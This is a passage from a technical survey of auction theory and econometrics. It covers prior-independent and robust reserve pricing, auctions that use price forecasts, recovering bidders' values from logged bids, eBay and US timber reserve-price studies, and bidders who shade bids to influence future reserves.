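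Myerson's virtual values give a short proof that, when all bidders share a regular distribution, the second-price auction with n + 1 bidders earns at least as much as the optimal auction with n. A seller who must always sell does best by giving the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, even if it is negative. Under a shared regular distribution, this is the highest bidder, so no auction that always sells earns more than the second-price auction. One auction that always sells runs the optimal auction on the first n bidders and, if none of them buys, gives the item to the extra bidder for free. It earns exactly the optimal revenue from n bidders, so the second-price auction with n + 1 bidders earns at least that much.

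The theorem fails without regularity. Suppose a bidder's value is 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. A single buyer facing a price of 100 pays 1 on average, while two bidders in an auction without a reserve pay 0.01, because the price is above 0 only when both values are 100. The added bidder must also resemble the others, since one who never values the item adds no revenue.

The theorem also limits what a seller can lose by setting no reserve. With n bidders, the second-price auction earns at least the optimal revenue from n − 1 bidders, which is at least (n − 1)/n of the optimal revenue from n. This is because a seller with n − 1 bidders could invent another, run the optimal n-bidder auction, and collect the real bidders' payments, which on average are (n − 1)/n of the total. The guarantee is therefore 50 percent of the optimum with two bidders and 90 percent with ten. When values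 are uniformly distributed, the auction earns 80 percent with two bidders and 99.99 percent with ten.

This guarantee holds after any shift, as long as the new distribution is regular and all bidders share it, whereas an outdated reserve earned nothing after values fell by half. Theorists call an auction with this kind of guarantee *prior-independent*. The seller sets the rules without knowing the distribution, but the benchmark is the optimal auction for the actual distribution. *Are Two (Samples) Really Better Than One?* (2018) credits Hartline and Roughgarden (2009) with starting the systematic study of these auctions.

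### A single sample

With only one buyer, a second-price auction with no reserve earns nothing, so the seller needs a source of information other than competition. Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan showed in 2010 that if the buyer's distribution is regular, a seller who sets the price equal to one past value drawn from it earns at least half of the optimal revenue on average.

*Bulow-Klemperer-Style Results for Welfare Maximization in Two-Sided Markets* (2019) notes that they also connected this result to Bulow and Klemperer's theorem. In a second-price auction with two similar bidders, each bidder faces the other's value as a price. One buyer facing a sampled price therefore pays, on average, half of what that auction collects. By Bulow and Klemperer's theorem, the auction collects at least the optimal revenue from one buyer, so the sampled price earns at least half of that optimum.

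If a buyer's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the sampled price earns 0.167 on average, two-thirds of the best possible 0.25. The worst case is a heavy-tailed distribution in which a fraction 1/(1 + p) of buyers would pay p. Very high prices then earn almost 1, while a sampled price earns 1/2 on average. *Randomization beats Second Price as a Prior-Independent Auction* (2015) reports that no deterministic rule for turning one sample into a price can guarantee more than half of the best possible revenue, and gives a randomized rule that does.

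With n bidders, using the sample as a reserve guarantees n/(n + 1) of the optimum. For two bidders, this raises the guarantee from one-half, without a reserve, to two-thirds. But if the bidders' values are uniform on [0, 1], the seller's expected revenue is 1/3 with or without the sampled reserve, because the gains from good reserves offset the losses from reserves that are too high.

If the sample comes from an old record, values may have fallen since, and even a slight fall can leave the price too high. The seller can avoid this by taking the sample from the current bidders. One bidder, chosen at random, cannot win, and that bidder's report becomes the reserve price for the others. Dhangwatnotai and colleagues used this idea for bidders with different regular distributions, provided that at least two bidders share each distribution. The excluded bidder cannot win whatever they report, so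 they have no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

Sometimes the seller has no sample and knows only a few facts about the distribution. Suppose one buyer's value lies somewhere between 0.1 and 1, and nothing more is known. The seller wants a price that does well under the worst distribution in that range, but there are several ways to define "worst":

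- *Maximin revenue* makes the lowest possible average revenue as high as it can be.
- *Minimax regret* makes the largest possible loss as small as it can be, where the loss is measured against a seller who knew the distribution. (This is the seller's regret, unlike the ex post regret of a bidder who could have gained by lying.)
- *Maximin ratio* makes the lowest possible share of that better-informed seller's revenue as high as it can be.

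The three criteria choose very different prices:

| Pricing rule | Lowest revenue | Largest regret | Lowest share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin revenue: always charge 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Minimax regret: random price between 0.37 and 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0% |
| Maximin ratio: 0.1 with probability 0.30, otherwise a random price between 0.1 and 1 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 30% |
| Compromise: 0.1 with probability 0.58, otherwise a random price between 0.33 and 1 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 18% |

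The regret rule never charges less than 0.37, because losing a buyer who would pay 0.3 costs the seller at most 0.3, while selling for 0.1 to a buyer who would pay 1 costs the seller 0.9. The ratio rule chooses prices near p with probability proportional to 1/p, so it collects 30 percent of the buyer's value on average, whatever that value is.

Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, warn that a seller can overfit to a criterion, much as one can overfit to data, and look for rules that do reasonably well on all three criteria. The compromise in the table achieves at least 58 percent of the best possible result on each. If the seller knows only the buyer's average value and that values lie between 0 and 1, a compromise can achieve 92 percent, while the rules designed for a single criterion can fall to 68, 58 or 44 percent on one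 of the others. If the seller also knows the variance, the compromise's figure falls from 92 to 86 percent. The extra information helps the seller, but it also raises the best possible results against which the compromise is measured.

### When the assumed set is slightly wrong

Some guarantees fail just outside the set of distributions the seller has considered. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, give an example in which the seller knows only that the buyer's median value is 1. The best revenue guarantee is 1/2, and the only way to achieve it is to charge 1, which at least half of buyers will pay. But if the median is really 0.999, half of buyers might have a value of 0.999 and the rest a value of 0, in which case the seller earns nothing.

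The guarantee fails because the price is tailored to one extreme distribution. When the median value is 1, the worst-case distribution has half of buyers valuing the item at 0 and half at exactly 1, and the best price against it is 1. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that, in problems with payments, a design matched to a worst-case distribution on finitely many values has a guarantee that is either trivial or fragile in this way. They therefore doubt that the simplicity of many worst-case designs shows that they are robust.

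Other assumptions lead to more robust prices. If the seller knows the mean and an upper limit on the average squared value, the best worst-case rule spreads its price smoothly over an interval, so a small error in the assumptions reduces revenue only slightly. The regret rule in the table is also safe, since it always charges more than 0.1. But if the known lower limit were 0.5, the best regret rule would charge exactly 0.5 about 31 percent of the time. It would limit regret to 0.35 for values of 0.5 or more, but a buyer with a value of 0.499 would never buy, so regret would jump to about 0.5.

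To fix this, Ball and Kattwinkel add every distribution within a chosen distance of the original set and solve the problem again. If the seller who knows the median allows for a Wasserstein shift of 0.001, a price of 0.955 guarantees expected revenue of about 0.456. This applies the last section's price discounting to a set of distributions instead of a single estimate. The seller still has to choose the distance, but a slightly larger shift than expected now reduces the guarantee only slightly.

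Calling a price "worst-case optimal" means little unless the seller states the set of distributions. For example, a price of 0.5 is optimal for a buyer whose value is uniform on [0, 1]. It is also worst-case optimal over all distributions in which the buyer would pay 0.5 with probability at least one half. Any price that is optimal under some prior is also worst-case optimal over some set of distributions.

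### Using a forecast without depending on it

*Auctions with Price Predictions* studies how much protection against a wrong forecast a seller can keep while still using the forecast. The seller has unlimited copies of an item, such as a software license, and at least two bidders who each want one. Before seeing their bids, the seller receives a forecast of the single price that would earn the most from them. The guarantees hold for every possible list of bidders' values, so the model needs no prior.

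The paper measures an auction by its consistency and robustness. *Consistency*, c, is the share of the best single-price revenue that the auction earns when the forecast is right. *Robustness*, r, is the share it is guaranteed to earn, however wrong the forecast is, of the best revenue from a single price that at least two bidders would pay. This easier benchmark is necessary because no truthful auction can guarantee a fixed share of the best single-price revenue when one bidder's value may be arbitrarily far above the rest.

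A deterministic auction cannot have both properties. Suppose the forecast is 1,000. If one of ten bidders has a value of 1,000 and the rest have a value of 1, the forecast is right, and the seller must offer that bidder a high price to earn much. To keep bidding honest, the seller can base that price only on the forecast and the other nine bids, which are all 1. If all ten values are actually 1, the seller sees the same nine bids when setting each bidder's price, so it offers everyone the same high price and sells nothing.

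The seller therefore has to randomize. With probability α, the seller charges everyone the forecast price. Otherwise, the seller ignores the forecast and runs the best available auction that needs no prior. With two bidders, this fallback offers each bidder a copy at the other's bid, which always earns at least half the benchmark. Consistency is α and robustness is (1 − α)/λ, where λ is 2 for two bidders and rises to about 2.42 for many. With α = 0.8 and two bidders, the seller earns at least 80 percent of the benchmark when the forecast is right and at least 10 percent when it is wrong.

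The paper proves that no truthful auction can improve on this trade-off:

c + λr ≤ 1

The proof weights each possible value z by 1/z². The total weight of values at or above p is then 1/p, so a price of p contributes p × 1/p = 1 to the weighted revenue, whatever p is. This fixes the total available from each bidder, so the more probability the seller puts on a high forecast price, the less is left for the lower prices that would protect against a bad forecast.

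Even a slight overestimate can eliminate revenue. If every bidder has a value of 10, setting the price at a forecast of 9.99 earns almost all the possible revenue, but setting it at a forecast of 10.01 earns nothing. An auction that achieves c + λr = 1 cannot guarantee any fixed share of the best revenue across even a narrow range of overestimates. Discounting the forecast by a random amount fixes this but leaves c + λr below 1.

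| Pricing rule, without the fallback | Forecast right | 10 percent too high | Twice the best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the forecast | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiply it by the largest of nine uniform draws | 90% | 38% | 0.2% |
| Multiply it by one uniform draw | 50% | 45% | 25% |

The last rule also guarantees 25 percent when the forecast is half the best price. Among guarantees that fall in proportion to the error, whether the forecast is too high or too low, no truthful auction can offer a better one. Hart and Nisan's fixed discount suits a seller who can say how large the shift might be, while a random discount keeps some revenue however large the error is. But a seller whose forecasts are usually close gives up a lot of revenue for that protection.

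### Predictions that are sometimes unrelated to the value

These guarantees allow for the most damaging error possible. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki, 2025) instead treats errors as random. In its model, the seller knows the prior and has a machine-learning prediction of each bidder's value. With probability γ, the prediction is a "hallucination", a random draw from the prior unrelated to the bidder's value. Otherwise it equals the bidder's value, possibly with some noise.

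Take one buyer with a value uniform on [0,1], no noise and γ = 0.8. The best price depends on the prediction as follows:

- Below 0.25, the seller ignores the prediction and charges 0.5. Even if a prediction of 0.1 is right, following it earns only 0.1, so the seller does better to bet that it is wrong.
- Between 0.25 and 0.625, the seller charges the predicted value.
- Above 0.625, the seller charges 0.625. A buyer with the predicted value will still buy, and so will many others if the prediction is wrong.

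This rule earns 0.270 on average. Always charging the predicted value earns 0.233, less than the 0.25 the seller could earn with no predictions. For some other priors, the seller should again charge the full prediction when it is extremely high.

The rule is fragile if correct predictions contain even slight noise, because half of them then exceed the buyer's value. Lobel and colleagues therefore subtract a small buffer from the prediction whenever the seller follows it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, their formula gives a buffer of about 0.03. The loss caused by the noise disappears as the noise shrinks.

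They also consider a seller who does not know γ and wants to minimize the largest regret over all possible values of γ. For a uniform buyer, this seller charges 0.5 when the prediction s is below 0.134, s when it is between 0.134 and 0.5, and √(s − 1/4) when it is above 0.5. The pattern is much the same, but the cap now rises with the prediction, to 0.866 at most. This pricing rule protects against a prediction system that becomes less reliable, although the seller must still know the prior.

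With two bidders, Lobel and colleagues simulated second-price auctions with a separate reserve for each bidder. The auction first removes bidders who bid below their own reserves. Lobel and colleagues compared their method of setting reserves with a *hybrid* that, for each γ, either ignores the predictions or uses them directly as reserves, whichever does better. The benchmark was the best auction in which the seller discloses the predictions.

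| Simulated setting | Their reserves | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest-tailed lognormal prior, no noise, lowest over γ | about 98% | about 82% |
| The same prior, truncated, with noise, γ = 0.5 | over 97.7% | 92–94% |
| The same prior, truncated, with noise, γ = 0.8 | over 97.7% | 83–88% |

Without the buffer, noise reduced the worst results for the new method's reserves to between 56 and 70 percent under the lognormal prior. Under a prior concentrated near the maximum value, the two methods usually came within one percentage point of each other, so the large gains depend on heavy tails. The simulations also favor the new method because the researchers knew the prior and γ, and tuned the buffer on the same settings they used to test it. The results show that the reserves work well when the model is right, but not how well they work when the distribution changes unexpectedly.

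### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

Anunrojwong and colleagues acknowledge that maximin revenue can be overly pessimistic when the seller knows little. In the earlier pricing example, if the buyer's value is actually uniform between 0.1 and 1, the best price earns 0.278. Always charging 0.1 earns 36 percent of that, the ratio rule earns 60 percent and the regret rule earns 80 percent. The compromise, which best balances the worst cases, earns only 46 percent. A seller with a few thousand true past values would also have no reason to fear that half of buyers value the item at 1 and half at 0.

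The reply is that past data can rule out such a distribution only for past buyers. In Feng's example in the last section, the same record was consistent both with no change and with a future in which a fifth of buyers would no longer pay the old price. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* partly supports both sides. It says that requiring theoretical guarantees can exclude auctions that do well on realistic data, but that those auctions can still fail badly when the distribution shifts or bidders adapt.

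The reply justifies preparing for distributions near the one in the historical record, but not ignoring the record and preparing for every distribution between two limits. The seller must still judge how far future values might shift from the record, and past shifts in the same market are the best evidence for that. Sellers whose records omit some bids have another reason for caution, because the data may not identify even the past distribution. Some researchers choose minimax reserves for that case.

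## Econometric studies: recovering values from logged bids

Most sellers who want to learn from past auctions have a log of bids, not a sample of true values. In a first-price auction, bidders bid less than their values. In an ascending auction, where the price rises until one bidder is left, a bidder may stop well below their value or never bid at all. In any auction with a reserve price, the log has no bids from bidders whose values are below it. Econometricians need a model of how people bid to recover values from the log, and they can only partly check that model against the log.

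### First-price bids

Suppose n bidders have independent values from the same distribution and play the equilibrium of a first-price auction. Let G(b) be the probability that a given rival bids b or less, and g(b) the density of those bids. A bidder with value v who bids b wins if all n − 1 rivals bid less, so the bidder's average gain is

(v − b)G(b)^(n−1)

A slightly higher bid wins more often but costs more whenever it wins. At the best bid these two effects cancel. Setting the derivative to zero gives

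v = b + G(b)/((n − 1)g(b))

Everything on the right-hand side of the formula comes from the log. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions*, proved that the bids and the number of bidders therefore determine the distribution of values, even if the analyst assumes no particular form for it, such as lognormal. In their two-step estimator, the analyst first estimates G and g and uses the formula to turn each bid into what *Structural Models of Auctions* calls a pseudo-value. The analyst then estimates the distribution of values from these pseudo-values.

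The two uniform bidders in the earlier example bid half their value, so G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, and the formula gives v = b + 2b/2 = 2b. This recovers every value exactly and leads the seller to the correct reserve of 0.5. A seller who mistook the bids for values would set a reserve of 0.25 and earn 10 percent less than with the correct reserve.

The formula recovers the right values only if its assumptions about the bidders are correct. If the analyst wrongly believes that there were three bidders, the formula becomes v = 1.5b and the seller sets a reserve of 0.375, which loses 3 percent of the maximum revenue. A wrong assumption about attitudes to risk reduces revenue more. Bidders who dislike risk bid closer to their values, because a higher bid makes losing less likely. If their utility is the square root of their gain, the two bidders with uniformly distributed values bid two-thirds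 of their value. The formula still doubles every bid, so the seller infers values of up to 4/3, sets a reserve of 2/3 and loses 8 percent.

This mistake can't be detected from the logged bids, because bids spread evenly between 0 and 2/3 are exactly what risk-neutral bidders with values up to 4/3 would make. Some other errors can be detected. In equilibrium, higher bids come from higher values, so if the formula assigns a lower value to a higher bid, the model must be wrong.

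### Bounds from ascending auctions

In the standard model of an ascending auction, each bidder holds down a button while the price rises and releases it when the price reaches their value, so the log would show every loser's value. In real auctions, bidders call out when they like, and the price often jumps. Suppose three bidders have values of 100, 80 and 60, and each bid must beat the last by at least 1. The bidder with a value of 60 opens at 20, the bidder with a value of 80 jumps to 70, and the bidder with a value of 100 wins at 80. Treating each loser's highest bid as their value would then give 70 and 20 instead of 80 and 60.

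In *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*, Haile and Tamer (2003) make only two assumptions about bidding instead of modeling it fully. Bidders never bid more than their value, and they never let a rival win at a price they would be willing to beat. In the example, the first assumption means the three values are at least 80, 70 and 20. The second means that neither loser's value is above 81.

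An analyst who has data from many auctions and assumes that values are independent can turn bounds on individual values into bounds on their distribution. Suppose the same two bidders meet repeatedly, the minimum increment is negligible, and the winning bid is 50 or less in 64 percent of auctions, while the losing bid is 50 or less in 75 percent. The lower of the two values is at least the losing bid and at most the winning bid, so it is 50 or less in between 64 and 75 percent of auctions. Both values therefore exceed 50 in 25 to 36 percent of auctions. If values are independent, that share is the square of one bidder's chance of having a value above 50, so the chance is between 50 and 60 percent.

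If bidders behave as in the button model, the upper and lower bounds meet at the true distribution. If the bounds cross by more than sampling error can explain, at least one assumption is false. This can happen when bidders' values are correlated, or when the items differ in ways that bidders see but the analyst doesn't.

These bounds also narrow the range of possible optimal reserves. In the example, a price of 50 earns between 25 and 30 from a single buyer. A price of 20 earns at most 20, so it cannot be optimal. Haile and Tamer rule out every price whose highest possible revenue is below the best guaranteed revenue, assuming that revenue has a single peak. The remaining range can be wide even when the distribution is known quite precisely. In one of their simulations, the true optimum was 42.1 and the estimated bounds averaged 28.4 and 67.7. But revenue varies little across such a range,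 so the seller can know roughly what a reserve will earn without knowing which reserve is best.

Their simulations also tested the older practice of treating losing bids as bidders' values. With this method, the true distribution lay outside the 90 percent confidence bands over most of its range, even when nobody made jump bids. Using only the winning bid, and treating it as an estimate of the second-highest value, worked much better but still failed in some cases.

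Bidders' low values are hard to recover because they rarely affect the price. With five bidders, the second-highest value, which sets the price, falls below the 10th percentile of the distribution in only about one auction in 2,000. Menzel and Morganti (2013), in *Large sample properties for estimators based on the order statistics approach*, showed that small errors in the distribution of prices can become much larger errors in the distribution of values inferred from it. Estimates therefore typically improve much more slowly with extra data than if the analyst saw the values directly.

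### When the top two bids are enough

A seller who only wants to set a reserve price may not need the distribution of values. On eBay, bidders enter the most they are willing to pay and the site bids for them, so eBay's records include the winner's maximum. Coey, Larsen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Optimal Online Auctions*, use these records to work out how past auctions would have ended with different reserves. A reserve below the second-highest bid would not have changed the result. A reserve between the top two bids would have become the price, and one above both would have prevented the sale.

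Suppose the top two bids in three second-price auctions were 100 and 60, 90 and 85, and 70 and 40. Without a reserve, the seller earned 60 + 85 + 40 = 185. A reserve of 70 would have earned 70 + 85 + 70 = 225, more than any other reserve.

This method allows any correlation between bidders' values, lets them come from different distributions, and works when the number of bidders is unknown. That number is often unknown on eBay, because someone who arrives after the price has passed their value doesn't appear in the bid records. But the method requires data from past auctions with no reserve or a secret one. It also assumes that changing the reserve would not change who takes part or what they are willing to bid. That assumption fails if bidders can wait for another listing, decide whether to enter after seeing the reserve, or bid low to influence later reserves.

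| | Guerre and colleagues | Haile and Tamer | Coey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | First-price | Ascending | eBay-style second-price |
| Bidding | Equilibrium | Two basic rules | True value, if the price is still below it |
| Values | Independent, same distribution | Independent, same distribution | Any correlation, any distributions |
| Number of bidders | Known | Known | Unknown |
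| Result | Whole distribution | Bounds on the distribution and reserve | Best single reserve |

Coey and colleagues tested how much allowing for correlation helps by simulating five bidders who all had the same value, drawn from a uniform distribution. A rival method that assumes independent values lost about 24 percent of the maximum profit when it also assumed a uniform distribution, and about 3 percent when it fitted a more flexible one. When they raised every past bid by 1 percent and left future bids unchanged, their own method set reserve prices too high, and more data did not correct the error.

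They then applied the method to 22 iPhone models sold on eBay between 2011 and 2015, with 1,144 to 11,733 auctions per model. For a seller with no use for an unsold phone, the best reserve raised revenue by less than 1 percent, and for most models the gain was not statistically significant. The top two bids were usually close together, which leaves little room for a reserve to raise the price. For a seller who could auction an unsold phone again, the gain over having no reserve was 22 to 44 percent, with each later auction discounted by 10 percent.

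For every model, the median number of past auctions the seller needed to come within 1 percent of the best revenue was 22 or fewer. This is far better than the researchers' own worst-case guarantee, which ensures only that the loss after 5,000 auctions is at most about 35 percent of the highest possible value. The estimated reserve converges slowly, and halving its error takes about eight times as much data. But revenue changes little near the optimal reserve, so these errors reduce it only slightly.

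### Values hidden by past reserves

Replaying the log does not work for reserves lower than any the seller has used, because a bidder who stayed silent at a reserve of 100 may have been willing to pay 99 or nothing. *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids*, by Lavanya Marla, Yunzong Xu and Boxuan Zhou, examines what a seller can still learn. The auctions are second-price, with honest bidders whose values are drawn independently from one distribution with a monotone hazard rate. The seller's records also show how many bidders stayed silent at each reserve.

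The best reserve depends on the hazard rate h(r), the rate at which willing buyers drop out as the price rises. A slightly higher reserve changes revenue only when exactly one bidder would meet the old one. That bidder usually pays a little more, but if their value lies between the two reserves, the seller loses a sale worth r. Raising the reserve therefore increases expected revenue as long as r × h(r) is below 1, and the best reserve is where the product reaches 1.

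Now suppose the old reserve was 1 and the hazard rate above it is 2. The table shows two distributions, P and Q, that fit the same log. The losses are for three bidders, as a percentage of the best revenue under each distribution.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate below 1 | 1.5 throughout | 0 up to 0.25, then 2 |
| Share of values at 1 or above | 22% | 22% |
| Best reserve | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Loss from keeping a reserve of 1 | 6% | 16% |
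| Loss from a reserve of 0.62 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Under either distribution, 78 percent of bidders place no bid, and the remaining bids follow the same pattern. With data from another million auctions at a reserve of 1, the seller could measure that share and pattern more precisely, but still could not determine whether to set the reserve at 2/3 or 1/2.

If the hazard rate is monotone and r × h(r) is 1 or less just above the old reserve, the hidden values don't affect the choice of the best reserve. The product is then also at most 1 at every lower price, so revenue rises all the way up to the old reserve, and the best reserve lies at or above it, where the bids are visible. Haile and Tamer had proved a similar result. If revenue has a single peak and the old reserve is below it, the visible bids are enough to find the peak. If the old reserve is too high, they are enough to show that it is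 too high, but not by how much. Under a monotone hazard rate, the old reserve can be at or below the peak only if no more than about 63 percent of bidders stayed silent.

The seller can also find the best reserve if the share of silent bidders is as large as the shape condition permits. In the example, the hazard rate at prices below 1 cannot exceed 2, so at most 86 percent of values can lie below 1. If the silent share equaled that maximum, the hazard rate would have to be 2 at every price below 1, and the best reserve would be 1/2.

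In all other cases, different distributions that fit the log have different best reserves. Marla and colleagues then choose the minimax-regret reserve, the one with the smallest worst-case loss. Raising the reserve increases the loss if the true optimum is low, and lowering it increases the loss if the optimum is high, so the minimax-regret reserve makes the two worst losses equal. For a given old reserve and number of bidders, it depends only on the share of silent bidders and the hazard rate just above the old reserve. With three bidders, it is about 0.62 in the example and loses less than 1 percent of the best revenue under every distribution that has a monotone hazard rate and fits the log. The minimax-regret reserve is always below the old reserve in these cases.

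The protection comes largely from the shape condition. In another example, the smallest worst-case loss is 1.65 percent of the best revenue if the distribution has a monotone hazard rate, 4.66 percent if it is only regular, and 22 percent with no shape condition.

How fast the seller learns depends on which quantities the data must supply. With N bidders who faced the old reserve:

- If the best reserve is among the visible bids, the expected loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.
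- If the silent share is as large as possible and the best reserve is no higher than the old one, the seller only has to count silent bidders, and the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N.
- If the log leaves the best reserve uncertain, the worst-case loss approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/N^(2/5). The seller has to estimate the hazard rate at the very edge of the visible data, using only bids just above the old reserve. No method can improve on this exponent for all smooth distributions.

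Fitting a standard family of distributions replaces the uncertainty with an assumption. Marla and colleagues simulated four distributions, one of them Weibull, that produce the same log, so no amount of logged data can show which is the true one. A seller who fitted a Weibull distribution to 3,000 records lost almost nothing if the true distribution was the Weibull one, but 2.5 percent under another of the four. The compromise rule lost at most 1.4 percent under any of them.

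They also used records of eBay auctions for the Palm Pilot M515, a handheld computer. In 132 auctions the opening bid was at most one dollar, so almost no values were hidden, and the researchers treated the 1,652 recorded bids as values. They then computed a new reserve from the visible bids in each group of auctions where sellers had chosen higher opening bids, and tested it in simulated auctions with three bidders drawn from the 132 auctions. The new rule checks whether the best reserve seems to be visible and uses the compromise if not.

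| Opening bid | Auctions | Estimated silent share | Loss from reusing it | Loss with the new rule | Loss with a Weibull fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 32 | 13% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| $50 | 9 | 35% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| $100 | 9 | 45% | 3.6% | 0.04% | 4.2% |
| $150 | 14 | 49% | 0.04% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| $175 | 39 | 70% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| $200 | 8 | 73% | 11.1% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| $215 | 11 | 80% | 25.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
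| $240 | 14 | 87% | 53.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |

Reusing the $240 opening bid loses 54 percent of the best revenue, because about nine in ten bidders would not pay that much. The new rule avoids nearly all of this loss with only 22 visible bids. It does worse than the Weibull fit when the opening bid is $50, and slightly worse than reusing the opening bid when that bid is $150 or $175.

The weakest part of this test is its estimate of the number of silent bidders, which eBay does not record. The researchers assumed that every auction attracted as many bidders as the one-dollar auctions did. For a $50 opening bid, this implies that 35 percent of bidders stayed silent, although only about 14 percent of values in the one-dollar auctions were below $50. Higher opening bids apparently deterred some people whose values exceeded them. The shape condition also needs checking, because it held for the Palm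 Pilot bids but not for the Xbox bids, where the compromise rule lost heavily at the highest reserve tested.

### Are actual reserves too low?

Haile and Tamer applied their bounds to timber contracts that the US Forest Service auctioned in Washington and Oregon between 1982 and 1990. The Forest Service set a reserve price for each tract from its own estimates of selling prices and costs. It also required bidders to register, so the researchers knew how many took part. They chose contracts lasting a year or less, for which independent private values seemed most plausible, and compared similar tracts.

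Reserves averaged about $54 per thousand board feet, in 1983 dollars, and winning bids averaged about $92. The best reserve depends on what the timber is worth to the government if it stays unsold. The table shows results for several such values. Changes in profit and the chance of no sale are calculated for a reserve in the middle of each range.

| Value of unsold timber | Bounds on the best reserve | Change in profit | Chance of no sale |
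|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $62–110 | −$3 to +$7 | 7–12% |
| $40 | $75–110 | −$1 to +$8 | 11–18% |
| $60 | $86–121 | +$3 to +$12 | 15–28% |
| $80 | $98–126 | +$7 to +$15 | 28–46% |
| $100 | $111–134 | +$17 to +$22 | 45–60% |

The actual reserve is below the lower bound in every row, and would be slightly below it even if unsold timber were worth nothing. But the case for raising the reserve is strong only if unsold timber is worth a lot. If it is worth $20, a reserve in the middle of the range might even reduce profit.

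The reserves were probably low because the Forest Service was not trying to maximize profit. Its rules required it to sell at a "fair market value" and to sell at least 85 percent of the timber it offered. It also had to supply the country with wood and look after forests. Haile and Tamer present their figures as the cost of pursuing these aims, not as evidence of a mistake.

The estimated optimal reserve may also be too high. Aradillas‐López, Gandhi and Quint (2013), in *Identification and Inference in Ascending Auctions With Correlated Private Values*, studied Forest Service auctions and found that bidders' values were correlated even after controlling for many features of each sale. When they allowed for this correlation, the profit-maximizing reserve was substantially lower than an analysis assuming independent values would suggest.

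Suppose, as an extreme case, that two bidders always have the same value, which is uniform on [0,1]. Without a reserve, the item sells for exactly that value and earns 0.5 on average, so a reserve can only lose sales. An analyst who sees only the prices and assumes the bidders' values are independent would think that the winner was often willing to pay much more than the price. The analyst would recommend a reserve of 2/3, which would reduce revenue by 44 percent.

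The best reserve is also harder to estimate without assuming that bidders' values are independent, because the sale price is then less informative about the winner's value. *Ascending auctions with bidder asymmetries* (2017) noticeably narrows the bounds on the best reserve for US timber auctions by accounting for differences between bidders.

A seller may also know less about the item than the bidders do. Andreyanov and Caoui (2022), in *Secret reserve prices by uninformed sellers*, study French timber auctions, in which sellers often keep the reserve secret and revise it after learning from the bids how good the tract is. A seller who must announce a reserve in advance cannot revise it this way, and an econometrician's estimate, made years later from all the bids, may be a poor guide to what that seller could have known.

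A seller who is unsure of the best reserve has reason to choose a low one. For the iPhones in Coey and colleagues' data, revenue fell sharply once the reserve passed a certain point, so setting it too high cost much more than setting it too low by the same amount. Many sellers stood to gain less than 1 percent from a reserve, so they had little to lose by setting none.

On eBay, low opening bids may be close to optimal. Einav, Kuchler and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Sale Strategies in Online Markets Using Matched Listings*, compared auctions in which the same seller had listed the same item with different opening bids. Their main dataset contains 7.7 million listings from 2009. They found that very low and very high opening bids should do better than intermediate ones, and that sellers' choices clustered at the two extremes. Demand of this kind violates regularity, so methods that assume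 a single revenue peak could recommend an intermediate reserve that is worse than either extreme. Einav and colleagues also found some signs of the bidding frenzies that low opening bids are said to set off, but no general effect.

Higher reserves may also discourage people from taking part, as the missing Palm Pilot bidders suggest. All the reserve estimates above assume that the same bidders would turn up whatever the reserve, so they overstate the gain from raising it if some would stay away. Measuring this effect requires data from auctions with different reserves, which an experiment like the one at Yahoo provides.

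## Theory and simulation: bidders who influence the data

The last section estimated reserve prices on the assumption that bidders ignore how the seller will later use their bids. Bidders who expect to return have a reason to consider this. Although a bid in a second-price auction does not affect the price its bidder pays that day, it does affect the price they pay tomorrow if the seller uses today's bids to set tomorrow's reserve.

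### One buyer who always returns

Suppose a seller offers an item every day to the same buyer, whose value is a new draw each day from the uniform distribution on [0,1]. The buyer reports a value and gets the item if the report is at least the current price. Now and then, the seller resets the price to whatever would have earned the most on the recorded reports.

If the buyer reports honestly, the seller learns to set a price of 0.5. The buyer then gains 0.125 and pays the seller 0.25 a day on average. If the buyer always reports half the true value, the reports are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and the seller sets a price of 0.25. The buyer still gets the item whenever the value exceeds 0.5, but pays half as much. This doubles the buyer's average gain to 0.25 and halves the seller's average revenue to 0.125.

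*Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2020) considers a more extreme strategy, in which the buyer never reports more than a tiny amount, such as 0.01. The seller never sees a higher report and so charges 0.01. The buyer then gets the item almost every day and gains 0.49 on average. Methods for learning from corrupted samples don't help, because they require that only a small share of the data be false, and this buyer supplies all the data.

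When the buyer reports half of every value, the record is the same as it would be if demand had fallen and an honest buyer's values were now uniform on [0,0.5]. If demand has fallen, the old price of 0.5 earns nothing, and the seller should cut it to 0.25. But if the buyer is shading, the cut rewards the buyer for it. A seller who instead commits to charging 0.5 forever removes the reason to shade and earns 0.25.

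No statistical test on these reports can distinguish the two cases, but other evidence might. Buyers who appear only once have no later price to influence, so if they are bidding less too, demand has probably fallen. The theorems about distribution shift take the shift as given and describe how well a rule copes with it. But when buyers bid low to influence later prices, the rule itself causes the shift, and a rule that responds more strongly to the data gives them more reason to distort it.

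### A rival reduces the problem but does not remove it

A bidder who shades risks losing the item to a rival, but the risk is small if the bidder shades only at values where doing so affects the reserve. Suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0,1], and the seller sets a common reserve using both bidders' past bids. One bidder is honest. The other bids 0.49 whenever their value is between 0.49 and 0.52 and is honest otherwise.

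This is enough to lower the reserve from 0.5 to 0.49. The shading bidder saves 0.01 whenever they win at the reserve, which happens in about a quarter of auctions, so they save about 0.0025 on average. They lose an item they wanted only if the rival's value also falls in that narrow range, which costs them less than 0.00001 on average.

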